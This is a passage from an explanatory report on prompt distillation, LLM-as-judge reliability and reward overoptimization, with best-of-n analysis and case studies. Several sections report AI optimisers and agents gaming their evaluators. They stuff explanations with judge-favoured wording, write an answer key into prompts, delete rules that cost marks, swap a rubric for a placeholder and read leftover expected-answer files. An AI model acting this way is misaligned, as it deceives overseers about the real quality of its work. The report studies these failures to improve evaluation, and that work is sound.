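| CLIK | 30.0 | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms |
| CLIK-B | 26.4 | 2.8 MiB | 3.3 ms |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 13.6 | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms |

The retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored below the model with no text, which scored 16.8, partly because it gave long answers to questions that asked for a few words. Its SQuAD answers contained 79% of the reference words, about the same as CLIK's, but were much longer. CLIK scored lower than the full text partly because it failed to store some facts. On passages about invented people and places, it answered 67.4% of questions correctly, compared with 91.4% when the text was in the prompt. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, CLIK's answer matched the passage 56.1% of the time, compared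 with 84.7% when the text was in the prompt. A company whose refund rules differ from the usual ones would probably see similar errors.

Answering the next question with an adapter is hardly faster than with a cached text. The adapter's advantage is that it uses less memory, which matters when a server handles many different texts at once. With 32 requests about 32 documents, CLIK generated 8,300 tokens per second, compared with 5,200 when using the full text. The support assistant gains less from this, because all its customers share one cached prompt.

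### Storing many texts

Suppose the company sells 300 products and wants to distil a manual for each. Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of storing that many texts: training a single adapter on each new text in turn, or giving each text its own adapter. With separate adapters, software picks a few candidates for each question by comparing it with the texts, and a small network chooses among them.

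| Qwen2.5 7B, questions about 300 short texts | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| No text | 13.5% |
| One adapter for all texts (three methods) | 0 to 0.9% |
| Separate adapters, chosen by software | 36.3% |
| Separate adapters, with the right one given | 43.3% |
| Three retrieved texts in the prompt | 63.9% |
| The right text in the prompt | 78.2% |

The single adapter left the model worse than if it had learned nothing, because each new text overwrote the earlier ones. Separate adapters avoided this, and picking the wrong one lowered the score by only about 7 points. Most of the gap between using adapters and putting the text in the prompt comes from distillation itself, since even the right adapter scored 35 points below the right text. However, the adapters needed only about 1/400 of the operations it takes to read three retrieved 4,000-token texts afresh.

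An irrelevant adapter also does harm. Keeping one always active lowered the same model's accuracy on common-sense questions from 85.2% to 72.4%. Zheng and colleagues recovered part of the loss by switching the adapter off when the adapted model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer exceeded a threshold. The original model then answered instead, which brought accuracy back to 79.4%. Zhong and colleagues measured less damage in their own test, where models with generated adapters kept about 96% of their accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

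Prompts can also conflict when one student learns from several at once, for example if a tone guide calls for a short apology and a refund procedure calls for a full explanation. *Flux-OPD* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities under each prompt and weakens the training signal where they disagree. It multiplies the correction by Z^β, where Z measures the overlap between the distributions and β sets how strongly disagreement reduces the correction. With β = 1, halving the overlap halves the correction. This should stop the student from learning a muddled compromise, but someone still has to decide which instruction should take priority.

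### Putting the prompt back

Putting the original prompt back in front of a distilled model's requests can lower its accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and hints into models for 14 combinations of task and model, then restored the original text. In 8 of the 14, accuracy fell, and the models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt.

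The training objective allows this because it constrains only how the student behaves without the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the student's outputs with and without the prompt. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the penalty reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. A company that distils its prompt should therefore test the new model before adding back any of the old instructions. If the training used LoRA, the company can remove the adapter and return to the original model and the written prompt.

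### When training pays for itself

Suppose a training run costs C, removing the prompt saves s per request, and the custom model costs e more per request than the standard one. The run pays for itself after

N = C / (s − e) requests

The table is based on a hypothetical $2,000 run and the prices given earlier for the support prompt. The last column adds $0.002 per request, the extra cost of a 500-token answer if the output price were 20% higher.

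| Saving per request | Break-even at the same price | Break-even if the custom model costs $0.002 more |
|---|---|---|
| $0.040, no caching | 50,000 requests | about 53,000 requests |
| $0.004, cached at a tenth of the input price | 500,000 requests | 1,000,000 requests |
| $0.002, cached on Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 requests | never |

Caching therefore removes most of the financial case for distillation. Changes to the prompt weaken that case further, because each new version must be distilled again. If the company revises its refund rules every month and saves $0.004 per request, it needs 500,000 requests a month to break even.

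The prices are only a guide, because the company would probably have to train an open model and run it on rented or owned hardware. For the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, removing a cached prompt saves about 16% of the operations per request, plus the memory for its cache. One-pass adapters avoid a separate training run for each text, but someone has to train the generator for each base model. Training CLIK's generator took 39,100 GPU-hours, or about $78,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

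Distilling only part of the prompt can make sense. The tone guide and the worked examples take up a lot of space and seldom change, so they are good candidates for training. Prices, deadlines and licence terms are short, change often and need to be exact, so they are better left in the prompt.

### What the student inherits

Once the prompt is in the weights, nobody can read it there. If the assistant starts quoting the wrong deadline, an employee can search a text prompt for the sentence responsible, correct it and compare the two versions within minutes. With a distilled model, the company has to correct the original text, train again and repeat its tests. It should at least keep that text, as programmers keep the source code of a compiled program. Wang and colleagues mention one advantage of a hidden prompt, which is that customers can't trick the model into reciting instructions that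 aren't in its input.

Distillation also copies mistakes, because its objective is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the prompted model and does not include the true reward. Suppose the prompt still contains an instruction, rewarded by the judge, to cite section numbers, and the assistant follows it in 90% of its replies. A perfect student would do the same. A student trained with reverse KL might cite them even more often, since that objective can favour the teacher's most common behaviour. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy rather than habits like this, so how fully such habits carry over is an open question.

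If the company used a text prompt, it could probably stop the needless citations by deleting the instruction. Distillation leaves no instruction to delete, so the company should look for such habits before it trains the model.

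## Why search against an imperfect judge goes wrong

The support assistant cites section numbers because an optimiser found that they raise the judge's score. During such a search, the judge can become less reliable in two ways.

In the first case, the judge stays the same but the answers change. Suppose the company checked its judge on ordinary replies, few of which cited a section, so the judge's bias toward citations hardly affected the grades. After the search, nearly every reply cites a section, and the judge's grades are much less useful for telling which replies are good.

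In the second process, someone changes the judge during the search. The company might notice the citations, add a line to the judge's rubric and run the optimiser again. The new rubric removes one error and may introduce others. Wahi calls the first process fixed-evaluator adaptation and the second co-adaptation. Most of the experiments and nearly all of the theory concern a judge that stays the same.

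### Agreement on average

Companies usually test a judge by comparing its grades with reference grades over many requests. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how a judge can get a decent result on this test and still choose answers poorly. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data.

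Landesberg then worked out what would happen if a system always returned the answer that GPT-5 graded highest. He measured this as recovery:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the answers chosen that way. Recovery was only 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

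The correlation overstates how well the judge chooses among answers because it also reflects how well the judge separates easy prompts from hard ones. All four answers to an easy prompt tend to be good, and all four answers to a hard prompt tend to be poor. Detecting this difference raises the correlation but doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's grades. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade 67% of the time, so the system had to choose between them at random.

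Including bad answers in the test makes a judge look even better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

Stronger judges do better. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and its recovery was 69.4%. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6%. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on a set of 7,000 pairs. But in a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than grading each answer separately. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one verified answer from five to eight candidates than at choosing between it and one alternative. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is right half the time with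 two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

Unlike a system that picks one answer, a prompt optimiser can compare two prompts on the same 50 requests. The difficulty of each request affects both prompts equally and cancels out, so the comparison depends on whether the judge can tell a better reply from a worse one to the same request. The judge's random mistakes partly average out over the 50 requests, but a consistent preference for section numbers doesn't, because it shifts scores in the same direction every time.

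### Noise and blind spots

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. This can happen for several reasons, only some of which make the true reward fall.

The mildest is random noise. Suppose the judge's grade is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If an answer's grade is x points above average, its true quality is on average

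x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points above average. With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. If both variances are 1, the best-graded of 100 answers has a grade about 3.5 points above average and a true quality about 1.8 points above average. A perfect judge would have found an answer 2.5 points above average. The noisy judge wastes some of the search, but drawing more answers still helps.

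The true reward falls only if the judge's errors are worse among the answers it grades highest. This can happen when the search produces answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the judge may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where people stop reading.

Such errors can matter a great deal even when they are rare. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) simulated a proxy that agreed perfectly with the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even if only the top 5% of answers are affected, 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one, and best-of-50 will then return an affected answer. From about 50 draws onwards, a rule that didn't always take the top-scoring answer achieved about 10% more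 true reward than one that did.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the best-known measurements of this decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

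The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. In both formulas, α determines how much optimisation helps at first, and β determines how strongly the judge's errors then reduce the reward. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

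With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.83, at about 2.8 nats (43 draws). It falls to zero at about 180,000 draws. Halving β doubles the maximum gain and moves the peak to about 180,000 draws.

In the experiment, larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula is therefore more convincing than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

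A stronger starting model did not exploit the judge more. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and considered both models too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. Current models are far more capable, so this result may not hold for them.

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same gain. Training can change a model in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward but still add to the divergence. A divergence of 5 nats therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for the two methods. They looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score.

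### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for the same decline in methods that train a model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The rise and fall seems to be general, but we can't tell from these data which formula is right.

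Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ran the newer experiment, reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, to test how far more data can postpone the decline. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that fit held for larger M, another gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, but for the two larger ones the square root fitted significantly better.

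They also derived a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the divergence from the starting model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a request. If p is 0.1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 6.4 nats. Moving further from the starting model can't help beyond that point, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. A company that uses a prompted language model as its judge can't apply this formula directly, because nobody knows what M would be for such a judge.

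### How the true reward changes with n

Best-of-n is simple enough to analyse exactly. Rank all the answers a model might give by the judge's score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If answers never tie, a single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws has the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. Its divergence from a single draw is

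KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the judge is any good. Best-of-8 moves the answers just as far with a perfect judge as with one that grades at random, so the divergence can't tell the company which kind it has.

This formula is only an upper bound for a real model, which can give the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For paragraphs of text, δ is usually tiny and the formula is nearly exact, but the formula can be far too high for yes/no answers.

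What happens to the true reward depends on how it varies with the judge's score. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | True reward among the answers the judge scores lowest | True reward among the answers it scores highest | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises with the score | rises with the score | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises with the score | falls with the score | rises, then falls |
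| Reward grokking | falls with the score | rises with the score | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls with the score | falls with the score | falls |

According to their theorem, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, whatever the true reward is, as long as it is bounded. This is too strong. The result does hold if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises. Suppose instead that the only correct answers are those between the 0th and 10th percentiles and between the 90th and 99th. The share of correct answers under best-of-n is then

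0.1ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

It falls from 0.190 at n = 1 to 0.180 at n = 2, then rises to 0.696 at n = 20 and falls to 0.366 at n = 100. A company that compared only one draw with two would wrongly conclude that selection didn't help. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n, assumes a single peak and requires a sample of true scores.

### Five possible answers

Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A model has only five possible answers, and two judges make different mistakes about them.

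| Answer | Probability | True reward | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A correctly ranks answers a, b and c, which make up 96% of the model's output, so it would look excellent in a check on ordinary answers. But it gives its two highest scores to d and e, which are rare and poor.

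The probability that best-of-n returns c is the probability that all n draws are a, b or c (0.96ⁿ) minus the probability that they are all a or b (0.8ⁿ). The same method gives the probabilities of the other answers.

| Draws | Judge A's average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 16 | 0.854 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
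| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

With 8 draws, the system returns c, the best answer, 55% of the time, and e appears among the draws only 4% of the time. With 1,000 draws, e is almost certain to appear, and judge A always picks it. The true reward is then a third of what the model achieved with no selection. Judge A's score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal this drop.

### A restricted search can fail sooner

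Wahi tests whether limiting the search is a safeguard by adding a stand-in for a prompt that can change the model's answers in only one way. The stand-in multiplies the probabilities of a, b, c, d and e by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t), then rescales them to add up to 1. The search can set t anywhere between −2 and 2, and it picks the value that gives the highest judge's score. Real prompts don't work like this, but the example shows what a restriction can and can't do.

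| | KL divergence (nats) | Judge's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, best-of-8 | 1.11 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| Judge A, restricted search | 1.22 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Judge B, best-of-8 | 0.67 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| Judge B, restricted search | 0.44 | 0.870 | 0.042 |

With judge A, the restriction keeps the true reward far above the 0.102 that best-of-1,000 ended with, because even at t = 2 the model gives answer e only about 11% of the time.

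With judge B, the restriction hardly helps. Judge B gives its highest score to answer a, which is worthless and already makes up half of the answers. A small shift of 0.44 nats therefore makes it much more common and cuts the true reward from 0.309 to 0.042. Best-of-8 under judge A shifted the answers more than twice as far and more than doubled the true reward.

Judge B also shows a practical limitation of the four regimes. As its score rises from e to a, the true reward first rises and then falls, which is the pattern for reward hacking. Yet the average true reward is already lower with two draws than with one, because its peak lies below n = 1. The theory includes such values because it treats n as continuous, but best-of-n needs at least one draw.

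### What a limit on divergence guarantees

A small divergence does guarantee something, and Wahi states it as a bound. Let g be the judge's average score minus the average true reward, so that g measures how much the judge overestimates the system. For a single answer, the judge's error is its score minus the true reward, and M now stands for the difference between the largest and smallest such errors. If the system has moved by a KL divergence of K, then

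|change in g| ≤ M · √(K/2)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that at most √(K/2) of the probability can shift between answers. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from the answer the judge underestimates most to the one it overestimates most.

For judge B, M is 0.95, so at a divergence of 0.44 nats, g can change by at most 0.44. It actually changes by 0.39, close to that maximum. For judge A with best-of-8, g can change by at most 0.75 but changes by only 0.10. Limiting divergence therefore limits how much worse the judge's overestimate can get, but it doesn't show how close a particular search will come to that limit or guarantee that the true reward improves.

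A company can't get even this guarantee by limiting the length of its prompt. Suppose the assistant opens one reply in 1,000 with a section number, and a new instruction of a dozen words raises this to 90%. The divergence is then at least

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats

which is about the most that best-of-1,000 can reach. Limiting the number of edits has the same weakness, and one edit can also replace a whole page. Such limits are still useful for other reasons. For instance, a person can review a short change more easily, and there is less room to copy test cases into the prompt. To know how far the answers have moved, the company has to compare the answers themselves.

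### Prompts, selection and weights

How much each of the three methods can change a model doesn't determine how risky it is to use against a flawed judge. Fine-tuning can alter a model in more ways than a prompt can. Wahi proves that if fine-tuning can reproduce every behaviour that a set of prompts can produce, the judge's worst possible overestimate is at least as large with fine-tuning as with those prompts. But a search doesn't necessarily find the worst case, and the method that can change the model more may change it in a harmless way.

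He shows this with three equally likely answers, all worthless, of which the judge overrates the second. One method can raise the first answer's probability to 70%, a divergence of 0.28 nats from the starting distribution, which makes the overrated answer less common. Another can diverge by only 0.013 nats, but it has the larger worst-case error because it makes the overrated answer more common.

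The methods also differ in how they find the judge's mistakes. Best-of-n seldom finds a flaw that appears once in 100,000 answers unless it draws tens of thousands of samples. One sentence in a prompt can make the same flaw common, and it then affects every customer. That sentence is easier to find if the judge explains its grades, because the explanations can reveal what it rewards. Prompt optimisers in real products have picked up phrases that judges reward in this way. Reinforcement learning can reinforce the flaw only after it appears in some rollouts, but can then make it common in ways that no short instruction describes.

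Wahi cites a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that leave the weights unchanged, with a 25-fold difference in an example about social-media engagement. That difference comes from one task and one scoring rule, and the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the methods. To tell which method is safer for its own assistant, a company needs to know which mistakes its judge makes and how easily each method can find them.

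Combining a new prompt with best-of-n can be worse than using either alone. In the five-answer example, suppose a new prompt raises the probability of answer e from 0.5% to 10%. Under judge A, best-of-8 then returns e 57% of the time, up from 4%. The best-of-n formula still limits the divergence from the model with the new prompt, but not from the model with its original prompt. Adding the divergences of the two steps doesn't give a valid limit either, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

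### When the judge changes too

Revising the judge can undo some of the damage. When developers train a model on human preferences, they can periodically collect new comparisons of its latest answers and train a new reward model on them, so that the judge's training data includes the kind of answers the search now produces.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new judge. If every round follows the same curve, the total gain in gold reward is

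k · (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)) = d · (α − β · ln d) + β · d · ln k

The last term is the benefit of replacing the judge. With β = 0.3 and d = 3, using four rounds instead of one adds about 1.2 to the gold reward. The other term stays the same, so the losses from random noise, which Gao and colleagues associate with α, remain. They didn't test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. It can't hold for very large k, because the predicted gain would grow without limit.

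The calculation also assumes that each new judge learns from fresh labels. If the support company asks a language model to improve the rubric after reading only the assistant's replies and the old grades, the new rubric contains no new information about which replies helped customers. The model might even add a rule that rewards section numbers, since the old judge gave high grades to replies that contained them.

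Changing the judge also makes progress harder to measure. Suppose a prompt averaged 7.5 under the old rubric and a new prompt averages 7.9 under the new one. The difference could come from the prompt, the rubric or both. To compare the prompts, the company has to grade the replies from both with the same version of the judge. If the new version gives the old prompt 8.1, then the new prompt is worse by that version's standard, even though its score looked like an improvement.

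## What prompt optimisers have done to their judges in practice

A language model can make a score diverge from the quality it is meant to measure, even when the model's weights are fixed. Two groups of researchers showed this in 2024, a year before GEPA appeared, using models that revised their own work in response to feedback.

### Feedback loops within a conversation

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied models that keep acting on feedback. Such a model gets better at its objective but can also cause more harmful side effects. They called this in-context reward hacking. In one simulation, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The same can happen when a model revises its plan of action instead of a text. Pan, Jones and colleagues reported that neither prompting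 nor larger models solved the problem.

When *LCO* (2026) repeated the tweet task, toxicity rose in 50% to 80% of the runs with unprotected models. The 50% figure is weak evidence, because random drift would also raise toxicity in about half the runs.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's scores with human ones. One copy of GPT-3.5 graded a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay. The two copies repeated this for five rounds with each of 23 essays. Three people then graded every version using the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. The judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores climbed and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Of the four items in the rubric, only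 grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model's general preferences in essays don't explain the gap. The gap was statistically significant only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, though 23 essays per setting are few enough to miss a small gap in the other settings. Pan, He and colleagues suspect that sharing a conversation leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

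With GPT-4, the judge still scored the essays too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models don't help, but the tweet experiment measured side effects, while the essay experiment measured whether the essays improved by the judge's own rubric.

Unlike an inflated score on a single essay, a scoring shortcut in an optimised prompt affects every later request that uses the prompt, as Wahi notes.

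### Why a score can rise without better answers

A search can raise the support assistant's score without giving customers better help. The optimiser may have copied answers to some training requests into the prompt. The winning prompt may have scored well on the validation requests by chance. Or the prompt may exploit the judge, as the instruction to cite section numbers does. Each of these problems affects different scores.

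| What happened | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Held-out tasks, same judge | Held-out tasks, better evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains memorised answers | higher | no change | no change | no change |
| The winning prompt was lucky | no change | higher | no change | no change |
| The prompt exploits the judge | higher | higher | higher | no change |
| The answers improved | higher | higher | higher | higher |

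The table assumes that the three sets of tasks share no topics and that only one thing happened at a time. In real searches, several usually happen at once. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining different forms of exploitation into a single rate, because exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the test environment work in different ways.

### An answer key that earned nothing

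Lumer and colleagues designed their study of a research agent to tell memorisation from real improvement. The agent runs on GPT-5.4 and has two system prompts, one for an orchestrator, which plans the work, and one for a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of news articles. GEPA's reflection model was GPT-5.5. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of four checks: whether the links work, whether the cited sources are relevant, whether they support the specific claims, and whether the citations are numbered correctly. Language-model judges assess relevance and support.

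In 240 rollouts, GEPA produced six revisions of the original prompts. The best one, described earlier, gained 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks but only 0.079 on the held-out ones (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), so the validation figure overstated the gain by a factor of 2.6. The improvement was real by the judges' standard, because two more searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the held-out tasks. In the first search, though, 287 held-out tasks improved and 147 got worse.

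The useful edits were instructions for the agent to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. The average score for factual support rose from 0.53 to 0.62 on a sample of 200 held-out tasks.

GPT-5.5 also wrote an answer key into the prompts, listing training questions with their answers and the addresses of the sources. The key took up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's, or about 1,700 of the 3,611 words in total. Across the seven versions, the share of memorised text rose along with the validation reward, with a correlation of 0.83. But looking up training answers couldn't have helped with the validation questions, because the training and validation tasks had no topics in common.

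Lumer and colleagues then tested the prompts on the 24 training questions, where the key should have helped most. The reward rose by 0.090, about as much as on the held-out tasks. The agent got 92% of the answers right with either prompt, so it was already finding nearly all of them by searching, and the key could help little. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics covered by the key and 0.154 for the others. Lumer and colleagues think the key may have hindered the agent, but with 48 questions in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

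The answer key probably survived because the same edits also added useful rules, and GEPA's score doesn't penalise useless text. It could have helped an agent that couldn't look the answers up. Lumer and colleagues expect more pressure to memorise in narrow fields where the same questions recur. Customer support is one such field, and a refund deadline copied from a training answer would keep scoring well until the company changed the deadline.

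### The winner's curse

Memorisation doesn't explain the gap between validation and held-out gains, so Lumer and colleagues attribute it mainly to luck in selecting the winning prompt, known as the winner's curse. In the earlier example, the same effect made the top scorer among 20 equally good prompts look far better than the rest.

The research agent's data allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect there. When the optimised prompts replaced the original ones, the changes in reward on individual held-out tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Dividing by √24 gives an error of 0.065 in the difference between two prompts' validation averages. If each prompt contributes equally to this error, dividing by √2 gives 0.046 per prompt. The largest of seven independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.35 standard deviations above zero, so picking the winner should overstate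 its reward by about 0.06 at most.

The actual gap was 0.123, about twice as large. The winning prompts scored 0.093 higher on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones, while the original prompts scored 0.030 lower on the validation tasks. Nobody had selected the original prompts for their score, so their part of the gap must be due to chance or slightly harder validation tasks.

In the other two searches, the gaps were 0.160 and 0.034. Lumer and colleagues argue that memorisation would have produced a steadier gap. The average of the three gaps is still higher than selection alone would predict, so the validation tasks may also have suited the new instructions by chance.

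### Feedback that names the failure

In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues changed how the judge scored the agent during the search. They ran each version twice and tested all the resulting prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks with the same scoring.

| What the reflection model received | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback on each check | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| The same, with only three reward levels | 0.150 | 0.079 |
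| The same, with each report scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| A single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

They conclude that separate feedback on each check makes the gain carry over to new topics. If the feedback says that a cited page doesn't support a claim, the reflection model can write a rule about checking pages. It can't derive that rule from a reward of 0.6 alone. This is compatible with Melcer and colleagues' finding that wrong answers in the feedback did little harm, possibly because identifying the kind of mistake matters more than supplying the right answer.

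The evidence that a single number makes the agent worse is weak. One of the two searches found no improvement, so the average of −0.021 implies that the other lost about 0.042, which could be chance with 120 tasks. Two searches per version are also too few to rank the other three versions.

To see how much of the gain came from rules that a person could write, Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key from the winning prompts. On 100 held-out tasks, this "recipe" gained 0.047 over the original prompts, about 57% of the full version's 0.083 gain. Neither the 0.047 nor the remaining 0.036 is statistically significant on its own, so the percentage is very rough. The result suggests that a company could use such rules without the key, but not that its staff would have thought of them, because the rules also came from the search.

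The agent's reward rose, but so did its average token use, from 146,000 to 193,100 per query over six test queries. Almost all of the extra tokens were input, and the agent was no slower.

Some of the gain could still come from exploiting the judges. One of the researchers graded a sample of 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The factual-support judge matched the researcher's grades 80% of the time, and seven of its nine errors were accepting a source that was close to the topic but didn't support the claim. A search could learn to produce more such sources. But when Claude Opus 4.8 did the judging instead, the gain on the same 12 tasks was larger (0.129 against 0.069). This is evidence against exploitation, although 12 tasks are too few to settle it.

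### Incidents in a production system

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a clearer case of exploitation in a system he ran for several months. His optimisers rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and rating code, using ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases.

In the compliance suites, an agent has to flag faulty clauses and explain what is wrong with them. A judge compares each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge was sensitive to wording and once failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. An optimiser then made the prompt change mentioned earlier, which filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. This raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving precision.

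Wahi doesn't say how many cases these percentages cover. His compliance suites have at most 19 cases, and at that size 23.1% is only possible as 3 out of 13. A pass rate of 80.0% isn't possible with 13 cases, so the two rates probably come from different numbers of cases. The old score may also have been too low, since the judge had been failing valid explanations. Part of the rise could have been a correction for that, but it still wasn't evidence that the agent had become better at its job.

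Other incidents had little to do with how the judge rated things. In one, an optimiser was supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt.

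In another case, faulty software had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant. The agent lost marks for correctly pointing out missing tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Some agents could also read files left over from earlier tests, including the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite, but 68.1% without file access. A more accurate judge wouldn't have prevented any of these failures, because the faults were in the software, the labels or the agents' access.

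Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by tuning its prompt. Its ratings then matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the 54 include the 15, as seems likely, its ratings matched for 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Overfitting to the 15 tuning directories could explain much of this drop. Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers had rated the other 39. If the 15 tuning directories were the ones the engineers rated, the drop also reflects the switch from the engineers' ratings to the model's.

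The judge was tested on all 54 directories in each of six rounds. It gave 25 matching ratings at the start, and 24, 25, 24 and 23 after four rewrites of the rubric and instructions. Having the judge write its reasons before its rating, with the same rubric, then raised the number to 28. Wahi takes this as evidence that constraints on the output work better than more instructions. The result is promising but not firm, because each round was run only once and the difference was five directories.

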